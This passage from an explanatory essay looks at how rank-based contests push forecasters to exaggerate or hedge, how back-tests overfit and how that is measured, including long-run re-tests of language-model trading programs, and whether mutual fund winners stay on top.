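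With a very large number of forecasters, the weight *A* that each puts on the private clue solves ν*A*² = τ(1 − *A*), where ν and τ are the precisions (one divided by the variance) of the public and private information. When the precisions are equal, *A* is 0.62 instead of the honest 0.5, and the forecaster reports about 3.24%. If the public information is nearly worthless, *A* and the honest weight both approach 1 and the distortion disappears, because forecasters no longer cluster around a common starting point that each would want to avoid.

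Anyone who knows the rules of such a contest can work out the forecasters' private clues from their forecasts. But the forecasts overshoot, so people who predict unusually high growth tend to predict too high. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two studies of real forecasts that found this pattern.

Not every reward for relative performance makes forecasters bolder. Ottaviani and Sørensen also modeled forecasters who want clients to think them well informed, with no formal prize. If clients expect honesty, such a forecaster does best to shade towards the public view, since a forecast far from it is more likely to look foolish. In equilibrium, clients expect this shading, and forecasts end up vaguer than they need to be but don't lean in either direction. A real forecaster may therefore lean towards or away from the public view depending on whether the reward is a high ranking or a reputation for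 being well informed.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated contests that reward the top few places. In one, a forecaster who knows the exact range of likely answers faces 30 less accurate rivals over five questions about quantities. By reporting honestly, this forecaster finishes in the top three 13.5% of the time, not far above the 9.7% expected by chance. Misstating the likely range on one question raises this to 16.2%, and on two questions to 17.3%. After about ten questions, the benefit of distorting a single one mostly disappears.

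They also simulated ten yes-or-no questions with 35 forecasters, most of them skilled. Skilled forecasters who took their answer closest to 50% and moved it at random to 0 or 100% reached the top five most often. Unskilled forecasters came next, then skilled ones who exaggerated a little on every question, and honest skilled forecasters came last. Moving an even-odds answer to one extreme worsens the score by 0.25 on average, but half the time it improves the score by 0.25, which can be enough to pass a tightly packed group.

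The prize can be prestige or adoption rather than money. Sempere and Lawsen point out that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open chooses its "Superforecasters" from the top 2% of its users, and that the title carries prestige. A developer who adopts whichever language model tops a benchmark also rewards rank, without intending to.

### Why a leader should play safe

Competition can lead a forecaster who is well ahead to shade their reports toward their rivals' instead of exaggerating. Suppose that an expert knows that each of 100 independent events has a 40% chance, while all the rivals believe 50% and report it. The formula for the gap implies that the lower report wins if the share of events that happen is below the midpoint of the two reports. An honest expert therefore wins if fewer than 45% of the events happen, which occurs about 82% of the time. Reporting 45% instead raises the threshold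 to 47.5% and the chance of winning to 94%.

The expert now scores worse on average, but the expert's score moves more closely with the rivals' scores, which makes an upset less likely. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, call this hedging and compare it to a sports team slowing the game down to protect a lead, rather than taking long shots as a team that is behind would.

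Monroe and colleagues showed that when one expert knows far more than the other forecasters, rough honesty cannot be an equilibrium, however many questions the contest has. Many people had assumed that enough questions would make everyone roughly honest. But if everyone reports roughly what they believe, the expert does strictly better by moving their forecasts halfway towards the rivals' forecasts.

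The gain from hedging may be tiny, however. In one of their examples, the expert can predict 32 events with 90% confidence and the others cannot predict them at all. Against rivals who report 50%, an honest expert who reports 90% would lose about one time in 1,200, while one who moves halfway, to 70%, would lose about one time in 180,000. Both risks shrink further with more events. Hedging matters more when the expert's lead is modest, as in the 40% example.

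A forecaster who knows less than the leader should do the reverse. Suppose an expert gives a single event a 10% chance and has one rival who knows nothing. In equilibrium, the expert reports 0% and the rival chooses 0% or 100% at random. The rival then wins 30% of the time, compared with 10% for honestly reporting 50%, which would win only if the event happened. Monroe and colleagues also solved a case with two events, where both players vary their reports at random, but nobody has yet found the equilibrium for more than two.

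They also identified a case in which two forecasters stay roughly honest. Each must think that the contest is close and be quite unsure what the other will report. A slightly better score then raises the chance of winning roughly in proportion, so each forecaster does best by maximizing their expected score, which means reporting honestly. The limit on how far their reports can stray from their true beliefs shrinks as questions are added, as long as the contest stays close. But if one forecaster is even slightly more skilled, a long enough contest will separate their scores and the result will no longer apply.

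Monroe and colleagues expect the result to weaken with more than two forecasters, because each then has to beat the best of all the others. They conjecture that real contests usually contain a group of good forecasters and a long tail of weaker ones, and that even the good ones will exaggerate. They also conjecture that with enough questions the best forecaster will usually still win. If they are right, a contest could identify the best forecaster and still collect distorted forecasts.

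MacKay describes hedging a lead in the York contest. With a few matches left, MacKay switched to more cautious probabilities, close to the bookmakers' odds. The forecaster in second place turned out to have been submitting the bookmakers' odds all along. MacKay could hedge this way because players submitted forecasts round by round and could see the standings.

Strategic reporting also takes effort. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest winner who built one model of the games and another of what competitors were likely to submit, then chose entries to maximize the chance of winning. The organizers wanted only the model of the games. Some contest designs make honest reporting the best strategy, though few organizers use them.

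### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

The variance of the gap is 4*p*(1 − *p*)(*q* − *p*)², which is the average penalty for the distortion, (*q* − *p*)², multiplied by 4*p*(1 − *p*). The variance equals the penalty on an even-odds question and is smaller than the penalty on any other question.

A fund manager who stakes a tenth of the fund on a fair coin toss at even odds raises or lowers that year's return by 10 points with equal probability, and the expected return stays the same. Ranking funds by one year's return therefore lets managers add variance without lowering their expected return. Forecasters ranked by one year's Brier score can also add variance, but doing so makes their expected score slightly worse.

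The difference narrows when returns compound. A manager who makes that bet every year reduces the fund's compound growth by about half a percentage point a year, because recovering from a 10% loss takes more than a 10% gain. The log score works in the same way. MacKay explains this through the Kelly rule, which gives the fraction of their money a bettor should stake for the fastest long-run growth. For a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, at even odds, the fraction is 2*p* − 1. The expected growth rate of the bettor's money is then the bettor's expected log score minus the bookmaker's.

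In the hidden-coin contest, the forecaster who always reports two-thirds corresponds to a bettor who stakes a third of their money on heads at even odds on each toss. If the hidden coin is biased toward heads, 100 tosses will typically multiply the money by almost 300. If it is biased toward tails, the bettor will typically be left with almost nothing. The average log score counts the full size of both results, while a ranking after one contest shows only whether this bettor came first.

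The gambler's average loss from guessing becomes visible over several separate contests, each with its own hidden coin. In each contest of 100 tosses, the gambler should finish about 5.7 points ahead of the honest forecaster after a correct guess and 17.4 points behind after a wrong one. To lead after ten contests, the gambler would normally need at least eight correct guesses, which happens roughly one time in eighteen. The fund manager's coin tosses don't lower returns on average, so if we simply add up the yearly returns, the manager will be ahead of an otherwise identical fund about half the time, however many years go by.

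## Back-tested trading strategies compared with their later results

A ranking of trading strategies by return ought to have many lucky ones near the top. To check whether real rankings do, we can compare the back-tests that made strategies look good with the same strategies' results on data the back-tests did not use. A handful of studies allow this comparison. The results on the unused data are usually far worse, but a strategy can disappoint for reasons that have little to do with variance.

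### Four causes of a worse later record

Suppose a trader tests 200 versions of a trading rule on ten years of prices and keeps the best one. Part of that version's performance is luck, which will not carry over to other data. This is the selection effect again, with versions of a rule in place of rival forecasters.

High variance enlarges the selection effect because luck has more influence on each version's results. But high variance alone doesn't cause a decline, since a volatile strategy picked without looking at its record is about as likely to beat its past results as to fall short of them.

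Later information can also leak into a back-test. A test that applies today's S&P 500 membership to 2005 includes companies that went on to succeed and leaves out those that went bankrupt. Information also leaks in through memory, since anyone who designs a rule in 2015 knows roughly which shares did well in 2012.

Lastly, the edge may have been real until competitors found it and traded it away. Each cause should leave a different trace:

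| Cause | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Selection from many trials | The shortfall grows with the number of versions tried, and it appears on any fresh data, even older data |
| High variance | Among equally searched strategies, the volatile ones lose more of their return |
| Leaked information | The shortfall begins where the leak stops, and a longer back-test does not remove it |
| Competitors | The edge holds up on older data and fades once other people know about it |

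### Amateur algorithms and bank products

Quantopian was a website where members of the public wrote trading algorithms and tested them on past prices. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the back-tests of 888 of these algorithms with their results on at least six months of later prices. The back-test Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Volatility, maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) and features such as hedging were better predictors.

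The 2.5% figure doesn't necessarily indicate overfitting, because six months is so short that the back-tests might have predicted almost nothing even without it. Over six months, the noise in an annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, a four-year back-test with no overfitting would explain only about 6% of the variation in the next six months. If the true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.3, it would explain about 1%.

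They also found that the more back-tests an author had run on an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short, which is better evidence of selection. Variance alone would not produce that pattern, and competitors probably would not either, because they had only a short time to find and copy one amateur's algorithm.

Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez made a similar comparison for strategies that investment banks sell as "alternative beta", which follow fixed rules rather than a manager's judgment. They started with about 3,000 strategies and kept the 215 that were unique and had enough data, according to MathInvestor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports a median Sharpe ratio of 1.20 in the back-tests and 0.31 in live results between 2005 and 2015. The median deterioration was 73%, and the most complex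 strategies deteriorated by over 30 percentage points more than the simplest.

Selection alone could produce a gap this large. If each back-test covered ten years, for example, the noise in its Sharpe ratio would have a standard deviation of 0.32. The gap of 0.89 would then be about 2.8 standard deviations, roughly what the best of 250 equally good versions would gain by luck. The result for complexity fits this explanation, because a rule with more settings has more versions to try. But the banks were also selling the strategies openly, and the study cannot measure how much of the fall came from other traders using them.

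A later study by Suhonen and Lennkh covered the actual results of 349 strategies from 17 banks between 2008 and 2017. LeCompte's *Alternative Beta Live* gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.88 on an excess return of 0.80% a year. These figures imply a volatility of only 0.9%, far too low for a typical single strategy. The ratio probably describes a broad mix, in which the strategies' separate luck mostly cancels out, so it doesn't contradict the 0.31. The equity strategies had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.21.

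### Published predictors of share returns

Researchers have published many variables that seem to predict which shares will do well, such as recent price rises or low valuations. In a 2016 article in the *Journal of Finance*, McLean and Pontiff examined 97 of them. Compared with the period originally studied, average returns from trading on them were 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

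The gap between the end of the original data and publication helps separate the effect of selection from the effect of trading. Selection should lower returns as soon as the original data end, but most competitors can act only after they read the paper. McLean and Pontiff therefore treated the 26% decline before publication as an upper limit on the effect of selection, since some traders may have heard about a result early. They attributed the other 32 points to trading by people who had learned of the result. They also found that the portfolios built on published predictors moved more closely together after publication, as we would expect if the same investors had started to trade them all.

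Researchers also disagree about how many of the predictors were ever real. Harvey, Liu and Zhu, also in 2016, counted more than 300 published factors and argued that a new one should need a *t*-statistic above 3 instead of 2, because so many people had searched the same data. They concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics were probably false. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen replied in 2023 that most factors replicate, using a model that shrinks each estimate towards those of related factors, much like the shrinkage formula for trading records.

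McLean and Pontiff's figures suggest that at least some of the 97 predictors were real. If all of them had been flukes, their average return in the gap between the original samples and publication would have been around zero, a fall of 100%. The actual fall was 26%, so about three-quarters of the average reported return survived. This doesn't mean that three-quarters of the predictors were real, because the same result could come from many flukes with small reported returns and a few strong effects.

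### The probability of back-test overfitting

The researchers in these studies had to wait for fresh data. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, proposed a test that needs only the back-tests, provided that the researcher has kept the daily profits and losses of every version tried. It works as follows:

1. Put the results in a table with one row for each day and one column for each version.
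2. Cut the rows into 16 consecutive blocks of equal length.
3. Pick eight of the blocks, compute every version's Sharpe ratio on them, and note the winner.
4. Rank that winner against the other versions on the remaining eight blocks.
5. Repeat for all 12,870 ways of picking eight blocks out of 16.

The probability of back-test overfitting is the share of these splits in which the winner on one half ranks below the median on the other half. If none of the versions has skill, this share should be about 50%, since the winner is then no better than a random pick. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy when the figure is above 5%.

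They prefer this to the usual practice of holding back some recent data for a final check. A researcher often knows what markets did in the held-back years, and a single short stretch can make a strategy look better or worse than it is. A hold-out also doesn't correct for how many versions the researcher tried.

"The Probability of Backtest Overfitting" describes a search through 8,800 trading rules, each of which bought or sold on a fixed day of the month, using 1,000 days of randomly generated prices. The best rule, buying on the eleventh business day and holding for four days, had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27. The prices contained no real pattern, and the paper's test gave a 55% probability of overfitting. When a real monthly pattern was added to a random series, the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, but the probability of overfitting was only 13%. The Sharpe ratios alone would hardly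 have distinguished the two cases.

Bailey and colleagues also tested how the probability responds when one version is better than the rest. All the others had a Sharpe ratio of zero:

| Ratio of the best version | 100 versions, 1,000 days | 200 versions, 1,000 days | 100 versions, 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 1 | 70–80% | 75–85% | 40–50% |
| 2 | 10–20% | 20–30% | 0–4% |

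The top row is an artefact of the set-up. Bailey and colleagues adjusted each worthless version to have a ratio of exactly zero over the whole history, so a good half always came with a bad half. Without the adjustment, a lucky half would not make a bad half more likely, and the top row would be about 50%. The middle row overstates the risk for the same reason. The columns still show that overfitting gets worse with more versions and better with more days.

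The test has limits, several of which its inventors point out. It underestimates overfitting if the researcher hides failed versions. It cannot detect leaked information, because the leak improves the results in both halves of the data. It can also give a high estimate of overfitting when every version is good, because the version that performed best then has no real advantage over the others.

The same test would pass the election gambler. Suppose a hundred questions about 2025 all depend on the 2024 election, and we sort them into sixteen blocks and compare an honest forecaster with two gamblers, one backing each party. The gambler who backed the winner will usually lead on any eight blocks and on the other eight, so the probability of overfitting will be close to zero, even though that gambler has only an even chance of being right about the next election. Bailey and colleagues warn more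 generally that the procedure misses any change that falls outside the data.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The deflated Sharpe ratio of Bailey and López de Prado starts from the same worry but needs only the winner's returns, the number of trials, and how much the trials' ratios varied. It asks how likely it is that the winner's true ratio is higher than the ratio that the best of *N* worthless strategies would be expected to show. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) sets out the calculation in two steps. The benchmark is

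SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

where V is the variance of the estimated Sharpe ratios, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the normal distribution. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ SR + ¼(γ₄ − 1) SR²)]

where SR is the winner's ratio per day and T is now the number of days. Φ turns the result into a probability, and 95% is the usual pass mark.

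The remaining symbols, γ₃ and γ₄, are the skewness and kurtosis of the returns. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis is high when extreme days are common. A strategy that earns a little most days and occasionally loses a lot can have an attractive Sharpe ratio, so the formula lowers its score. For example, with a daily ratio of 0.1, a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 30, the number inside Φ shrinks by about 15%. But the formula can only use losses that have already happened, so a strategy whose big loss is still to come will look safe.

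In the earlier example of 100 strategies, the winner had a Sharpe ratio of 2.65 after one year. If it had been the only strategy tried, the probability that its true ratio was above zero would be 99.6%. But the best of 100 worthless strategies should show a ratio of about 2.53, and against that benchmark the probability is only about 55%. The winner would have needed a ratio of about 4.2 to reach 95%.

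With enough trials and a short enough test, the benchmark becomes too high to reach. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* records 545 trials and a test of 139 days, which gives a benchmark Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, or more than 4 a year. None of its strategies came close. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tested 901 versions of a rule for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. The best had a Sharpe ratio of just 0.28 and a deflated ratio of 0.423. Because the deflated ratio is below 0.5, the best version did slightly worse than the expected best of 901 worthless rules.

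The weak point is *N*, because researchers seldom report how many versions they tried and may not remember. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) uses language models to search for trading strategies and has the software log every trial. Even with a full log, researchers must judge how many independent attempts the trials represent, because 901 versions of one rule resemble each other and count as far fewer than 901.

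*Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that the same strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios in different back-testing programs. Correcting for the number of trials will not account for these differences.

### Language-model traders over two decades

FinMem and FinAgent are programs in which a language model reads news and prices, then decides whether to buy, hold or sell a share. Their developers tested FinMem on five shares and FinAgent on six, each over six months. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) reran both in FINSABER, a back-testing framework that covers 2004 to 2024. They presented their paper, *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, at the data-mining conference KDD in 2026.

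The reruns first covered October 2022 to April 2023, a period in which FinMem had looked good. FinMem's reported Sharpe ratio for Tesla shares was 2.68, but the reruns gave 0.93 with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 0.40 with the larger GPT-4o. For Microsoft, the reported ratio was 1.44 and the reruns gave −0.55 and 0.79, respectively. Much of the advantage disappeared even with the same dates, which suggests that the choice of model, the details of the set-up or run-to-run luck mattered a great deal.

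Li and colleagues then ran the programs on the same four shares over two decades, or for as long as each share had existed. The language models clearly led on annual return only for Tesla. FinAgent averaged 60% a year on Tesla, against 38% for buying and holding the share, but its Sharpe ratio was lower, at 0.55 against 0.63. These figures are averages over many separate two-year windows, so a few windows with very large gains probably account for much of FinAgent's return.

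Tesla, Amazon, Netflix and Microsoft are also famous because they did well, and choosing them leaks hindsight into the test. To avoid this, Li and colleagues drew new shares each year from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including ones that later dropped out. These are the average Sharpe ratios for two of their ways of choosing:

| How they chose the shares | Number of companies | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
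|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 91 | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| Recent price rises | 84 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

For shares with low volatility, buy and hold reached 0.70 and FinAgent 0.24. Buy and hold beat both programs by a statistically significant margin in all three cases. Li and colleagues also found no statistically significant alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the whole market does not explain. FinMem did poorly partly because it traded heavily, paying five to nine times as much in commission, relative to its size, as FinAgent.

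Most of the two decades came before the original test, which helps separate the possible causes. Competitors could not have traded away an edge in 2008 that a program first showed in 2022. Leaked information should have improved the results, since the language models may have read about these years in training. The remaining explanations for the weaker results are the original choice of shares and dates, luck, and differences in set-up.

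Two of the findings deserve less weight. Li and colleagues conclude that the programs are too timid in rising markets and too bold in falling ones, but they define a bear market as a calendar year in which the S&P 500 fell by at least 20%. The index fell by slightly less than 20% in 2022, so 2008 seems to be the only such year in the data. They also report that extending the test by two months turned FinMem's 23% gain on Microsoft into a 22% loss. But the two figures come from different papers, and Microsoft's share price rose over those two months, so the extra time is unlikely to explain such a large change.

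### What the studies can tell apart

McLean and Pontiff come closest to separating the effect of selection from that of competitors, because they measure returns separately for the gap before publication and the period after it. In Wiecki and colleagues' data, the number of back-tests is a direct sign of selection. In the FINSABER study, competitors cannot explain the fall for most of the data, and leakage is an unlikely explanation. The bank study found the largest fall but has the least evidence about its cause.

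None of these studies isolates variance, and most could not have, because they measure the fall in Sharpe ratios. In the example of 100 strategies, the best steady strategy's return should drop by 11 points the next year and the best volatile strategy's by 45, but the best Sharpe ratio in each group should fall by the same 2.25. Dividing by volatility removes the difference that matters to Paleka and colleagues' claim, which is about strategies that lead on raw results.

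A cleaner test would take algorithms that their authors had back-tested about equally often, rank them by raw back-test return, and compare how far the returns of the volatile and steady leaders fell in a later period. Quantopian's records contained the necessary data on returns, volatility, number of back-tests and later performance. Wiecki and colleagues used them to study what predicts later performance across all 888 algorithms, rather than what happens to the top-ranked ones.

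## Fund and trader records from one period to the next

Mutual funds publish returns that investors actually earned, and people usually rank funds by those returns without dividing by volatility. Fund records are therefore a more direct test than back-tests of the claim that volatile strategies lead a ranking and then fall back.

### The S&P scorecard

In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues rank actively managed US share funds by return within categories such as large-cap and small-cap (shares of large and small companies). They then count how many funds from the top quarter or top half are still there in later years. They include funds that later closed. The counts look sound, but their interpretation needs checking because the researchers' employer, S&P Dow Jones Indices, earns money by licensing indices and so benefits when investors switch from active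 managers to index funds.

To count as persistent in this table, a fund had to stay in its group every year through 2025:

| Starting group | Expected from luck | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Large-cap, top quartile of 2021 | 0.4% | 0% |
| Large-cap, top half of 2021 | 6.25% | 4.5% |
| All US share funds, top half of 2021 | 6.25% | 7.9% |
| Large-cap, top quartile of 2023 | 6.25% | 29% |
| Large-cap, top half of 2023 | 25% | 49% |

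The 0% is unsurprising, because only 164 funds were in that quartile and luck alone would have kept fewer than one of them there for four more years. The 4.5% is 15 funds out of 334, where luck would have kept about 21, give or take 4. Ganti and colleagues treat this as evidence that outperformance "tends to be the result of luck rather than genuine skill". But if returns were pure luck, the figure should be close to 6.25%, and a shortfall is no better evidence of luck than an excess would be. The figures for small-cap and mid-cap funds were both above 6.25%, at 9.8% and 8.2%.

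The yearly figures are much harder to explain by luck. Of the 164 large-cap funds in the top quartile of 2021, 33 were still there in 2022, and none of those remained in 2023. If each of the 33 had an independent one-in-four chance of staying, about eight would be expected to stay, and the chance of all 33 dropping out would be about 1 in 13,000.

The likely reason is that many of those funds had made the same bet. Fund managers often favor either growth shares, which are expensive because investors expect fast profit growth, or value shares, which are cheap relative to current profits or assets. According to FTSE Russell's *Russell 2000 Index quarterly chartbook* (2026), large value shares lost 8% in 2022 while large growth shares lost 29%. In 2023, growth gained 43% and value 11%. A fund that led in 2022 because it held value shares was therefore likely to lag in 2023.

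Growth stocks then led again in 2024 and 2025, which helps to explain the 29%. Of the 173 large-cap funds in the top quartile of 2023, 50 stayed there for both of the next two years, compared with about 11 expected by chance. The same measure was 0% in the previous year's scorecard, and it's hard to believe that fund managers as a group became that much more skilled within a year.

The luck column in the table assumes that each fund's luck is independent of the others'. Funds with the same style share much of their luck, so a ranking of hundreds of funds may depend on a few events, just as a hundred questions about 2025 may depend on one election. Persistence looks high when growth stocks lead for several years and absent when leadership switches. Leadership also switched from large companies to small ones in the first half of 2026. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio report in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year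 2026* that S&P's small-company index gained 24% against 10% for the S&P 500, which had led for the previous three years.

Ganti and colleagues also compare whole five-year periods. They expect half of the top-half funds to stay in the top half by luck, and they find that every category of share fund falls well short. That benchmark is too high because their percentages count funds that closed, merged or moved to another category as failures to repeat. Among large-cap funds in the top half for 2016–2020, 40% were in the top half for 2021–2025, 35% were in the bottom half, and the rest had left the ranking. Of those still ranked, 53% repeated, about what we would expect from luck.

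### Why the best small-cap funds became the worst

Small-cap funds did something else. This is where the best and worst small-cap funds of 2016–2020 ended up, with 113 funds in each group:

| Position in 2021–2025 | Top quartile of 2016–2020 | Bottom quartile of 2016–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Top quartile | 3% | 31% |
| Second quartile | 1% | 19% |
| Third quartile | 16% | 4% |
| Bottom quartile | 58% | 0% |
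| Merged or closed | 11% | 25% |
| Changed category | 12% | 21% |

Among the top funds that neither closed nor changed category, 75% later fell to the bottom quartile. That is three times the share expected if the first ranking had been pure luck, since the funds would then have spread evenly across the four quartiles. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the excess, because it would bring lucky funds back to average, not below it.

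Style explains most of this. *SPIVA U.S. Scorecard*, by Liu and Sinha, shows that a small-cap fund needed to return 16.8% a year over 2016–2020 to reach the top quartile. Half of growth funds returned at least 18.6%. The cut-off for the top quarter was only 9.7% among value funds and 12.3% among core funds, which mix the two styles. These figures imply that roughly nine in ten funds in the overall top quartile were growth funds.

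Then the styles changed places, as the average annual returns of small-cap funds show. The later figures, from S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA U.S. Scorecard Mid-Year 2025*, cover a window that starts half a year too early, in July 2020:

| Five years to | Growth funds | Core funds | Value funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 18.2% | 9.7% | 8.2% |
| June 2025 | 7.1% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

Index returns for the same period are consistent with this. Franklin Templeton's *US small caps stay positive, micro caps take the lead* gives 8.9% a year for small value shares and 3.2% for small growth shares over the five years to December 2025. The whole gap opened in the first two years. FTSE Russell's *Russell 2000 quarterly chartbook* (2024) shows that value gained 28% in 2021 and lost 14% in 2022, while growth gained 3% and lost 26%. Small growth shares did better in each of the next three years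 but did not close the gap.

We can roughly estimate how much of the reversal was due to style. Growth funds made up about 35% of small-cap funds and had filled nine-tenths of the top quartile in the earlier period. If they also filled nine-tenths of the bottom quartile in 2021–2025, and luck decided which growth funds landed there, almost 60% of the earlier winners still in the ranking would have ended up in the bottom quartile. Luck alone would have put 25% there, and the actual figure was 75%.

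Some of the remaining gap probably comes from differences among growth funds, since the winners of 2016–2020 were likely those that had bet most heavily on growth. Growth funds as a group also seem to have bet more heavily on growth than S&P's index of small growth shares. They beat it by about 4 points a year in the five years to 2020, then trailed it by about 3.6 points a year in the five years to June 2025. Lazzara (2021), in *SPIVA and Style*, named style bias as one reason managers of smaller-company funds did comparatively well in 2020.

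None of this shows that a style must reverse. Growth shares may have become too expensive by 2020, in which case their fall was price mean reversion, or they may have been unlucky when interest rates rose in 2022. We cannot tell which from one switch. The preceding pair of windows showed persistence instead. Liu and Sinha, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2020*, found that 48% of the top-quartile large-cap funds of 2011–2015 were in the top quartile again in 2016–2020, and only 3% had fallen to the bottom quartile. Of the top-quartile small-cap funds, 27% repeated and 12% fell to the bottom quartile.

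The later reversal also appeared in Europe. Edwards, Di Gioia and Smith, in *Europe Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, found that 46% of the top-quartile UK share funds of 2016–2020 were in the bottom quartile for 2021–2025, while 3% stayed in the top quartile. Yet within 2021–2025, 16% of European-domiciled share funds that started in the top half stayed there in all five years, compared with the 6% expected by chance. Edwards and colleagues suggest that this persistence came from momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well. Funds that benefit from the same trend can stay near the top for several years and then fall together when it ends.

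### High-yield bond funds

High-yield bond funds lend to companies with a substantial risk of default. In the same five-year comparison, 18 of the 38 top-quartile funds (47%) repeated, and only three fell to the bottom quartile. Of the 33 that stayed in the ranking, eight or nine would have repeated by chance. The 47% rate is the highest among the eight separate categories that Ganti and colleagues cover, and the next highest is 29%, so some of it may be a selection effect. Still, the gap between the 18 repeats and the eight or nine expected by chance is too large to dismiss easily.

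Skill is one possible explanation for why some bond funds keep ranking highly. Another is that some funds routinely hold riskier bonds, which pay more interest, and can therefore lead for a long time if defaults stay low. Fees may matter too, because they vary less from year to year than returns do. Returns tend to differ less among bond funds than among share funds, so a fee half a percentage point lower can move a bond fund a long way up the ranking.

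A high rank did not mean that a fund had beaten the market. Liu and Sinha report that high-yield funds returned an average of 6.4% a year over the five years to 2020, compared with 8.6% for the index, and that only about one fund in twenty beat the index. Most funds in the top quartile must therefore have trailed it.

Rankings over shorter periods were also less stable. Of the 41 high-yield funds in the top quartile in 2021, only one stayed there every year through 2025. A five-year average can therefore show a steady difference between funds that is not visible in the yearly rankings.

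### How missing funds create false persistence

Funds that perform poorly close more often. Among US share funds, 23% of those in the bottom quartile for 2016–2020 merged or closed in the next five years, compared with 10% of those in the top quartile. A database that drops closed funds overstates average returns and can make performance appear to persist even among funds with no skill.

Suppose there are 200 funds. Half are steady and gain or lose 2% each year with equal chance, and half are volatile and gain or lose 20% with equal chance. No manager has any skill. Any fund that loses 20% closes, and the database deletes its record. After two years, all 100 steady funds remain, along with an average of 25 volatile funds, each of which has gained 20% twice.

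An analyst splits the 125 surviving funds by whether they gained or lost in their first year. The 75 that gained averaged 6.7% in the second year, and the 50 that lost averaged 0%, so the winners seem to have repeated their success. But with the deleted funds included, the first-year winners averaged 0% in the second year.

Brown, Goetzmann, Ibbotson and Ross (1992) identified this effect in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*. Funds with high returns in the first period tend to be more volatile, and a volatile fund that survives the second period has probably done well in it, because a bad result would have closed it. The paper's numerical examples showed that the effect could be large enough to account for the persistence that researchers had reported. The effect requires both missing funds and unequal volatility. If every fund were equally volatile and closed only because of a bad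 second period, a good first period would not help predict the second.

In *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997) showed how to recognize this false persistence. A very bad first year, like a very good one, is a sign of high volatility, so the funds that survive one should also have done well in the second period. Plotting second-period returns against first-period returns therefore gives a J, in which the worst funds from the first period do better in the second than the mediocre ones, and the best do better still. Lasting differences in skill should instead give a line that rises all the way.

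The S&P scorecards for US funds avoid most of this problem because they use a University of Chicago database that keeps the records of closed funds. The funds still differ in volatility, but without missing funds this doesn't create false persistence in average returns. It does affect which funds rank at the top and bottom, as in the example of 100 strategies.

### Carhart and the studies that followed

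In *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997), Carhart followed 1,892 US share funds from 1962 to 1993, including those that had closed. Each January, he sorted the funds into ten groups by their return over the previous year and held each group for a year. The top group then beat the bottom group by about 8 percentage points a year, which looks like strong persistence.

Differences in company size and momentum among the shares that funds happened to hold explained 4.6 points of the 8-point gap in returns between last year's best and worst funds. The best funds tended to own last year's best shares, and those shares tended to keep rising for a while. Funds that deliberately pursued momentum did not earn more after costs. Differences in fees explained another 0.7 points of the gap, and trading costs about 1 point. The only significant persistence left was among the worst funds, which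 kept doing badly.

More than 80% of the funds in the top group changed each year, compared with the 90% expected from pure luck. Winners often became losers the next year, and losers became winners. Carhart noted that this is consistent with gambling by funds. It is about the closest the fund literature comes to directly supporting the claim of Paleka and colleagues, since volatile funds should be common at both ends of a ranking and should move between them. However, the pattern also fits funds that hold volatile styles without intending to gamble.

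Later studies found even less persistence over a year, though some found it over shorter periods. Bollen and Busse (2005), in *Short-Term Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, used daily returns to rank funds every quarter. The top tenth beat the return expected for their risk by 0.39% in the following quarter, but the advantage disappeared over longer periods. Choi and Zhao (2021), in *Carhart (1997) Mutual Fund Performance Persistence Disappears Out of Sample*, reproduced Carhart's result for the original years but found that the persistence disappeared in 1994–2018.

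Carhart's 8-point gap therefore seems to have depended partly on the period, as well as on momentum and costs. An investor who read the paper in 1997 and then bought the previous year's best funds every January would have gained little. Fees are a more reliable basis for choosing a fund, since a fund that charges 1.5% this year will probably charge about 1.5% next year.

### Separating luck from skill

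A lack of persistence does not rule out modest skill. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, asked whether the best long records are better than the best that luck would produce, rather than whether winners repeat.

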